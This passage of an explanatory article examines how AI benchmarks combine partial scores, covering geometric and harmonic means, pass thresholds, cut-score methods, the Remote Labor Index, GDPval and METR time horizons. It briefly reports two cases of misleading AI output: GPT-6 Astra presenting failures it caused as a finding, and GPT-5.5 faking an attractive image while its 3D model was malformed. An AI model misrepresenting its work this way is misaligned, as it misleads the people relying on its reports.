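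Dividing abilities more finely can lower a geometric mean. GPT-5 scores 60% for auditory processing because it recognises speech and has a fairly natural voice. It scores zero for rhythm, judging music and telling apart the sounds within words, so the geometric mean of all five abilities is close to zero. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. A simpler explanation is that almost any system will score near zero on a strict average if testers divide its abilities finely enough.

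As further support, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's scores depend on how hard its makers choose to make the tasks. In his own table, the later GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 88.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

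Still, he is right that some gaps matter more than an arithmetic mean suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that a system that scored 90% but had no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten domain scores alongside the total.

The gap is decisive against a claim that GPT-5 matches an educated adult across the board, but not against a claim that it can do useful work within a single session, where users can supply long documents or a search tool in place of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Reynolds suggests weakening a workaround in stages to test whether it adds to an ability the system already has or substitutes for one it lacks. Performance would drop only a little in the first case and collapse in the second.

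### A high average with a critical failure

Better weights can't fully solve the problem of a hidden failure, as Lonkar shows with a short proof. Take any weighted arithmetic mean in which the weights add up to 1 and the critical part has weight w, which is less than 1. System A scores 0 on the critical part and 1 on everything else. System B scores b on every part. Their totals are

$$S(A) = 1-w \qquad\qquad S(B) = b$$

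If b is above 0 but below 1 − w, system A ranks higher even though it fails the critical part completely and system B doesn't.

Suppose system A scores 100% on nine parts of a task and 0% on the tenth, which is critical. With equal weights, A scores 90% overall and beats a system that scores 85% on every part. Giving the critical part more weight makes such cases less likely but does not rule them out. If that part counts for half the total, A scores 50% and still beats a system that scores 45% on every part.

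Stricter averages, such as the geometric mean, have a milder version of the same weakness. Suppose A scores 1% instead of zero on the critical part and 100% on the other nine. Its geometric mean is 63%, so it ranks above a system that scores 60% on every part. The minimum would rank the two correctly, but it depends only on the weakest part, so a system could improve greatly at the other nine without changing its score.

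Lonkar proposes setting a separate limit on errors in each critical part and using the average only to rank the systems that stay within those limits. Doulcet and colleagues combine the two ideas by scoring how much of a page the software recovered, calculating a cap that falls with each serious error, and reporting the lower of the two. A nearly complete page with several wrong amounts therefore can't get a high score. On tables, the cap raised agreement with their severity policy from 50.0 to 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

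### Ten tasks out of 498

Penalising weak results heavily can go wrong too. SWE-fficiency is a benchmark of 498 tasks in which an AI agent tries to make existing software run faster. For each task, testers divide the speed of the agent's version by the speed of an expert's version to get a ratio r, so an agent that matches the expert gets 1. The final score is a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{498}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)}$$

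A task adds 1 to the sum in the denominator if the agent matches the expert, 0.5 if the agent is twice as fast, and 1,000 if the agent scores the floor of 0.001. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and scored 0.001 on the one remaining task would score only 0.33 overall.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined the published results of eight AI systems. Each system's worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task carried 33.6%. Without that task, its score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34.

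The final scores are therefore a poor guide to typical performance. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks, and its median ratio was 1.006. Yet its final score was 0.155, which a reader might take to mean that its programs ran at about a sixth of the expert's speed.

There is a good argument for the harmonic mean here. The value 1/r is the running time of the agent's program divided by that of the expert's. If every expert version takes an hour, the sum of these values is the total hours the agent's versions take, and a program that runs for a thousand hours dominates that total. The total matters to anyone who has to run all 498 programs.

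SWE-fficiency's rule for failures makes its scores harder to interpret. It treats a failed attempt as if the agent had left the program unchanged, so the penalty depends on how much the expert sped the program up. A failure gets a ratio of 0.5 if the expert doubled the program's speed and 0.002 if the expert made it 500 times faster. Two agents with the same number of failures can get very different scores if one of them failed on tasks where the expert's speedup was much larger.

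Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with the floor raised from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum. Six of the eight systems changed rank. Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first with a score of 0.952, Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, and GPT-5 fell from second to fifth. Chen and colleagues don't claim that 0.5 is the right floor, but the ranking depends heavily on how severely the benchmark penalises its worst cases.

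Rankings also differ between benchmarks with different scoring rules. GSO, which also tests whether agents can speed up software, counts a task as a success only if the agent at least matches the expert. GPT-5 came second on SWE-fficiency but seventh among the same eight systems on GSO. The two benchmarks ranked 9 of the 28 pairs of systems differently. Applying GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results reduced this to 6, so the scoring rule explains some but not all of the difference.

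### Trying other weights

A sensitivity check recalculates a result with different weights, or a different type of average, to see which conclusions still hold. Some rankings hold under any choice of weights. For example, GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it can't rank lower under any set of weights or any of the means described above, although the overall scores of 57% and 27% could change.

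A check can also show the range of scores that different weights produce. If each domain can weigh from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's score ranges from 43.5% to 70.5%, and GPT-4's from 15.5% to 38.5%. The ranges don't overlap, but both are so wide that quoting either model's score to the nearest percentage point overstates its precision.

Reynolds recommends publishing the equal-weight score beside a range of this kind. He treats a difference of more than ten points as a sign that a model's abilities are very uneven, and a difference of less than five as a sign that equal weighting did no harm. The second inference is risky because changes in different weights can cancel out. For example, a model with one very strong domain and one very weak one will keep the same total if both weights rise by the right amounts.

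When two systems have different strengths, it helps to calculate the weight at which their order reverses. According to Vaintrob, one of Google's Gemini 3 models seemed to solve about 40% of the main FrontierMath problems and 20% of the hardest tier, while another solved about 60% and 5%. The first model scores higher overall only if the hardest tier counts for more than 57% of the total. Readers who think it should count for less can agree that the second model did better without agreeing on an exact weight.

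Leaving out one task at a time shows whether the score depends heavily on a few results, as on SWE-fficiency. Regrouping the tasks shows whether it depends heavily on the choice of categories, as with GPT-5's memory. If either change moves the score a lot, the separate scores are more informative than any total.

None of these checks can show which weights are right, since that depends on what the reader wants to know. They also can't make up for work the benchmark leaves out. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical abilities such as movement and touch, so reweighting their ten domains can't show whether an AI can control a robot well enough to repair a pipe.

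## When does an average mislead, and when does a threshold?

Ranking two systems by their average partial score can give the opposite order from ranking them by the number of tasks they complete. Suppose system P meets 80% of the criteria on each of five tasks, while system Q meets all the criteria on two of the tasks and 30% on the other three. P has the higher average, 80% to 58%, but Q completes two tasks and P completes none.

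The count depends on the threshold, or cut score, that a result must reach:

| Cut score | Tasks P passes | Tasks Q passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 5 | 2 |
| 81% | 0 | 2 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

Which system is more useful depends on how much of a flawed result a person can reuse. Suppose a person needs ten hours to do each task and one hour to check an AI's result. Without AI, the five tasks take 50 hours. If repair time is proportional to the share of criteria missed, they take 15 hours with P and 26 with Q. If the person has to redo every flawed result from scratch, they take 55 hours with P, which is longer than without AI, and 35 with Q.

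An average is the right summary if each criterion met saves about the same amount of work. A threshold is right if a result is useless until it reaches the mark and no more useful beyond it. Most work is between these two cases. Here, P saves more time than Q if a person can repair each of P's results in less than six hours.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from the AI research group Epoch AI, describes a small trial in February that tested AI systems on three tasks its own staff do: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and publishing a finished article online. The systems failed all three. One copied most of an article to the publishing site but made up the footnotes. Claude Opus 4.5 received about forty comments on its draft article over two rounds, and the researcher still preferred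 to rewrite it from scratch. A rubric might have given that draft a respectable score even though the draft saved no work.

A larger test followed in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

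The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or requested revisions to every result if a person had submitted it.

They also argue that meeting 65% of a rubric doesn't put models 65% of the way to automation, in time or in difficulty, because the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' capabilities. An experiment like that could earn points for its question, code and presentation and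 still lead a reader to a false conclusion.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November round in which Epoch graded newer models by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but on a data centre analysis task, two Claude models met the lower standard Epoch would expect of a contractor. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings.

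Between the two rounds, the best average rose by 17 points, but the number of tasks at employee standard stayed at zero. If the tasks and marking were comparable, the zero hides real progress. But someone who saw only the 82% average might expect to hand over four fifths of the work. The contractor standard helps because it adds a second threshold, which some models had reached.

The zero also partly reflects Epoch's choice of tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch had kept the task, Fable 5.1 might have completed one of 12 tasks instead of none of 11. Dropping solved tasks keeps attention on what models can't yet do, but it also keeps the count near zero however many tasks they master. Listing the dropped tasks would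 show that progress.

Employees don't always meet the standard on their first attempt either. The researcher in the February trial usually gets plenty of comments from colleagues on a draft. Marking employees' unaided first drafts would show how much of the shortfall is specific to AI.

### How far apart the two figures can be

The gap between an average and a completion rate depends on how the failures are spread across tasks, as with SciCode's subproblems. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), models search thousands of untidy files to produce office documents. In June, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks because, like system P, it nearly always missed at least one.

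GPT-6.2 Astra was more like system Q when it controlled a simulated humanoid robot in another of the company's benchmarks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that it averaged 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It got full marks for moving around a warehouse, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. It attempted each of the ten tasks ten times, so those four account for 40 of the 61 completions. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. The average and the completion rate are fairly close, but a reader couldn't tell from either one which tasks the model fails.

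### Work that a client would accept

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives no partial credit. It contains 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes a project if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects the agent passes.

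Mazeika and colleagues considered a detailed rubric for each project, but in early trials work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They instead asked judges for an overall verdict with written reasons. The judges agreed more than 94% of the time, which is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds because almost everything failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

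| Published | System | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 of 240 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 of 240 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 of 240 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 of 240 |

The mid-2026 figures are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last figure is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Some of the improvement since launch comes from better harnesses. By mid-2026, agents could spend up to 24 hours on each project and use more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent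 criticised their work before they submitted it.

When nearly every attempt fails, a pass rate can barely distinguish between systems. Grok 4 scored 2.08% and GPT-5.2 scored 2.50%, a difference of one project. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked judges which of two AI systems had come closer to completing a project, and combined the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The ratings showed steady improvement while every system still failed at least 97% of the projects.

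#### AI judges and the pass mark

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

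The judge ranked the models almost exactly as people did, so it could still help track relative progress. But its pass rates implied that AI could do two or three times as much freelance work as it really could. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaw, and AI systems are still weak at operating such software. Hong found a related problem in Epoch's November test, where AI models preferred their own output to better human work.

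#### Wins and ties on GDPval

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, also compares AI with professionals on work tasks from a wide range of occupations. Experts see a model's work beside a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties.

Readers may assume that 100% on such a measure means "as good as a professional", but a system can be as good as a professional with a much lower score. If two people are equally good and a share t of their comparisons end in ties, each of them wins or ties in

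$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

of the comparisons. That is 50% with no ties and 67% if a third of the comparisons are ties. The automation rate also counts wins and ties, so a second freelancer who attempted all 240 projects would probably score below 100% too.

GDPval compares a model's work with a human professional's, and the Remote Labor Index also tests whether a client would accept the work. If the comparison is the only test, a model can lose with usable work because the human's was excellent, or tie with poor work because the human's was also poor.

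GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, according to Epoch AI, but scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The difference in the kinds of work probably explains more of this gap than the difference in scoring. GDPval focuses on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web research, while the Remote Labor Index has whole projects in areas such as video and 3D design.

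The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests also differ in the type of work and the standard for passing, which may be why Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% of the freelance projects but none of Epoch's 11 tasks. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a 41.3% chance of passing each task would fail all 11 only about three times in a thousand.

### The same gain at two cut scores

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 used thresholds in a similar way. It required American states to report the percentage of pupils whose test scores reached a level called "proficient", and let each state choose its own cut score. *The Problem With "Proficiency"*, a 2008 article by the educational measurement specialist Andrew Ho, shows that the choice of cut score can distort trends and comparisons between groups.

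If pupils' scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by half a standard deviation, the share rated proficient rises from 50% to 69% when the cut score is the old average, but from 2.3% to 6.7% when it is two standard deviations above that average. Two states whose pupils made the same progress could therefore report gains of 19 and about 4 percentage points because they use different cut scores. The gain is larger when the cut score is at the average because many pupils score near it, so more of them pass it as they improve.

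Gaps between groups can change in misleading ways too. Take two groups whose averages are one standard deviation apart, and let everyone in both groups improve by half a standard deviation:

| Cut score | Stronger group proficient | Weaker group proficient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, before | 16% | 2% | 14 points |
| High, after | 31% | 7% | 24 points |
| Low, before | 98% | 84% | 14 points |
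| Low, after | 99% | 93% | 6 points |

The weaker group seems to be falling behind when the cut score is high and catching up when it is low, even though the real distance between the groups hasn't changed.

Changes in AI pass rates can also mislead. From launch to mid-2026, the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose by about 13 points, and by November it had risen by another 25 or 26. The later gain was almost twice as large in percentage points, but if the quality of an AI's work, relative to what each project requires, follows a bell curve with a constant spread, the later gain was smaller, at 0.78 standard deviations compared with 0.96. Because the later gain took about half as long, progress still sped up on this measure, though by much less than it did in percentage points. Nobody knows whether quality follows such a curve, and changes in the harnesses also affect the comparison.

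Readers also need to know the starting score to interpret a gain. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal follow-up to GDPval. If that score is a rate of wins and ties, then under the same bell-curve assumption, a 6.2-point gain equals 0.16 standard deviations from a starting score of 50%, and about three times as much from 90%.

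### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Strict thresholds can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. This matters for safety and business because a useful or dangerous ability might arrive without warning.

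Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the models. Their argument is partly mathematical, and it uses the same multiplication as the ten-step expense claim. If errors are independent, steady progress on the single digits of a ten-digit answer gives this result:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
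|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a researcher marks only whole answers, the score barely changes until the model gets about 70% of digits right and then rises rapidly, even though the share of correct digits rises steadily throughout. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the debate, similarly reports that exact-match scores jump, while the probability that a model gives to the correct text improves smoothly and predictably as models grow.

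Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

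Suppose a model gives each of four options a 25% probability, and later gives the correct one 40% and the others 20% each. If it always picks the likeliest option, its accuracy on that question jumps from 25%, the rate for random guessing, to 100%. Its Brier score falls only from 0.75 to 0.48. If a jump is due only to measuring accuracy, it should therefore disappear under a smooth measure such as the Brier score.

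Du and colleagues found that all three measures stayed flat until the model's training loss, its error in predicting text, fell below a certain level, and then all began to improve. They proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues had acknowledged that some jumps might be real.

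Other replies concern what "ability" should mean. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail measure but gradually on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the answer depends on how a score relates to mastery of the task, as well as on the measure's mathematical form.

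For somebody who needs all ten digits to be correct, the rise in the pass rate from 35% to 90% is a real improvement. But a forecaster who tracked per-digit accuracy could have predicted it. The pass rate is therefore better for deciding whether to use a system now, while per-digit accuracy is better for predicting how later systems will perform. An average across many tasks can also mislead forecasters, because sudden gains on different tasks at different times can add up to a smooth curve.

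### How to justify a cut score

A cut score is easiest to justify when it follows from a decision. Say a company will use an AI's results without checking them. Each good result saves an amount B, and each bad one costs an amount C. If p is the chance that a result is good, using the system pays when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The success rate a system needs depends on how much a success helps and how much harm a failure does. If a good chart saves $20 of work and a bad one wastes $5, automation breaks even at a 20% success rate. If a correct payment saves $20 of work but a wrong one costs $380, the break-even rate is 95%. Epoch can partly automate its charts with a model that succeeds only "most of the time", perhaps because a designer can spot a bad chart quickly. The threshold for a warning about dangerous behaviour may need to be far lower, because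 a model that rarely succeeds at it can still do great harm.

That formula sets a threshold for how often a system must succeed, but testers still have to decide how good a single result must be. The Angoff method is one of several ways to set the cut score, or pass mark, for a professional exam. Experts imagine a candidate who is only just good enough and estimate the chance that this candidate would meet each criterion. If the estimates for five criteria are 90%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 70%, the candidate would meet four on average, so the cut score is four out of five. The experts may disagree, and a candidate can pass by meeting any four criteria, even if the fifth matters most.

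The contrasting-groups method starts from real work. Experts or clients first decide which results they would accept, without seeing the marks, and testers then look for the mark that best separates the accepted results from the rejected ones. In an invented trial with 100 results, the verdicts might look like this:

| Rubric score | Results | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 40 | 2 | 38 |
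| 70–89% | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 90–99% | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

A cut score of 90% would pass 6 results that clients rejected and fail 11 that they accepted, for 17 mistakes in total. A cut score of 100% would make 27 mistakes and one of 70% would make 29, so 90% is the best of the three if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If passing a bad result does ten times as much harm as failing a good one, 100% is better, because it passes only one bad result. The data don't show how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, so somebody has to decide that and explain the decision.

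A cut score can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. In the invented trial, clients rejected one result that had received full marks. This problem led Mazeika and colleagues to ask judges directly whether a client would accept the work. Their approach doesn't need a cut score on a rubric, but it depends on the judges' idea of a reasonable client.

Some errors justify failing a result outright. According to IBTimes UK, the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA gives a submission zero on its main measure if it contains a material factual error, such as an invented citation. Few clients would accept work that cites a case that doesn't exist, however well written it is. This rule would be harder to defend for a first draft that a lawyer plans to check line by line.

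Testers can make any cut score more credible by setting it before they see the results and by marking professionals' work in the same way. If most professionals fail, the cut score describes an ideal rather than an ordinary standard of work. Testers can also publish the share of tasks that reach each possible mark, so that readers can apply their own cut score. For the two systems at the start of this section, P would be ahead at every mark above 30% and up to 80%, and Q at every mark above 80%.

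## Can partial capability be stated as a level of difficulty?

A pass rate rises if testers add easy tasks to a benchmark, even if the system stays the same. Testers can instead place tasks on a scale of difficulty and report the level at which the system succeeds at a stated rate. For example, a system might succeed half the time at tasks that take a person four hours. In principle, adding easy tasks shouldn't affect this result, because they are at a different point on the scale.

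### Reading at 80% and at 67%

Adult literacy surveys have reported their results this way for decades. They put readers and tasks on the same scale, from 0 to 500. A task's position is the score at which a reader has a stated chance, called the response probability, of doing it correctly. The International Adult Literacy Survey of the 1990s set this probability at 80%, and the OECD's later Survey of Adult Skills set it at 67%.

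To see what this does, suppose a reader with score θ does a task correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)/25}}$$

where b is the score at which the chance is 50%. An 80% chance then takes about 35 points more than b, and a 67% chance about 18 points more. Here are three invented tasks and a reader who scores 280:

| Task | Reader's chance of success | Task's position at 80% | Task's position at 67% |
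|---|---|---|---|
| Find a date in a short notice | 92% | 255 | 238 |
| Compare two phone contracts | 69% | 295 | 278 |
| Weigh conflicting claims in two articles | 31% | 335 | 318 |

This reader has a 69% chance of comparing the contracts correctly, so the reader "can" compare them if the response probability is set at 67% but not if it is set at 80%. The reader "can" find the date at either setting.

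The OECD kept the score boundaries between its literacy levels, so the new response probability didn't move anyone to a different level. Instead, the descriptions of what people at each level can do now included harder tasks. The response probability does affect how many people a survey counts as able to do a particular task. In a population with an average score of 270 and a standard deviation of 50, 31% of people could compare the contracts by the 80% rule and 44% by the 67% rule.

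### From task times to a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this method. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. METR's headline figure uses a 50% success rate, which is much lower than the rate used in either literacy survey.

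To set a time for each task, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions, METR relies mostly on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

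The next step is to fit a curve to the agent's results. In the version that METR described in March 2026, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

$$p\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

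Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 1. Its 80% horizon is 4 × (1.25 − 1), or one hour. Its 99% horizon is 240/99, or about 2.4 minutes. One could therefore describe the same model as handling four-hour, one-hour or two-minute tasks.

The slope also matters. With β at 2, the 80% horizon would be two hours and the 99% horizon 24 minutes. With β at 0.5, they would be 15 minutes and about a second and a half. Claude Opus 4.5 also had a shallow curve. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) reports that when METR first tested the model in 2025, its 50% horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

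Like the 50% scores described earlier, a 50% horizon could come from an erratic system or a selective one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a pattern between the two. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

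The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a manager could split them among 1,000 people. Its longer tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault.

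### Ord's half-life

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) offered a simpler model of why success falls with task length. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where minutes are measured in human working time. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work, because it must succeed on both days and the probabilities multiply as they do for independent steps.

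Under this model,

$$p\text{-horizon} = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

For the four-hour model, that gives an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

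In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more general curve:

$$p\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6. For a model with a four-hour 50% horizon, the three curves give very different results away from that point:

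| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's, with β = 1 | 60 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 20% |
| Constant failure rate | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6% |
| Declining failure rate, with k = 0.6 | 36 minutes | 12 seconds | 20% |

For a given horizon, a declining failure rate makes success more likely on long tasks than a constant rate would, but less likely on short ones, which is a problem when those have to be right. People's results had an even lower k, about 0.37, so a person with the same four-hour horizon would succeed more often than an AI at 16-hour tasks (31% of the time, by this formula) and less often at very short ones.

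The data don't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, because a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Suppose half of a set of two-hour tasks carry a 50% risk of failure in each hour and the other half carry a 10% risk. The average risk is 30% in the first hour. It falls to 24% in the second because a larger share of the surviving attempts are at the lower-risk tasks, although the risk within each task hasn't changed.

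The METR and Hamilton curves fit the data about equally well, with METR's slightly ahead, but the 99% horizon from Hamilton's curve is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's. Ord slightly favours Hamilton's curve on theoretical grounds but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. That uncertainty is a problem because a lot of useful work needs 99% reliability.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a January 2026 METR note on the method's limitations, one of the original study's main authors explained that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

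### How precise is a time horizon?

The January note was mainly a response to people who read too much into the figures. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the note left open whether the true value was nearer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the method needs some tasks that a model fails, and that Opus 4.6 could solve some of METR's hardest tasks.

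In March, METR examined how far reasonable changes to the analysis would move the results:

| Change | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Correct a mistake in fitting the curve | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Use other plausible curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others |
| Count no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
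| Adjust for errors in human task times | Roughly 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain |

METR has made the first correction, and the 12-hour figure already includes it. The other changes generally leave the results inside the published intervals, but that is as much because the intervals are wide as because the method is robust. Several also raise the 80% horizon, in some cases to double the published figure.

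The choice of curve can make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the best fit becomes shallower and crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

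The scale itself is uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Estimates are most common for the longest tasks, which matter most for new models. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer.

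A difficulty scale still depends partly on which tasks are chosen, because two tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. When the tasks changed, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

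The January note defends the rate of growth more firmly than any single horizon. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. This defence is weaker if the errors are concentrated in the long tasks, because only the newer models' horizons depend on those tasks. The original study found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. For models since 2023, the estimate was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones.

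### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It responded in November with an update that used new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

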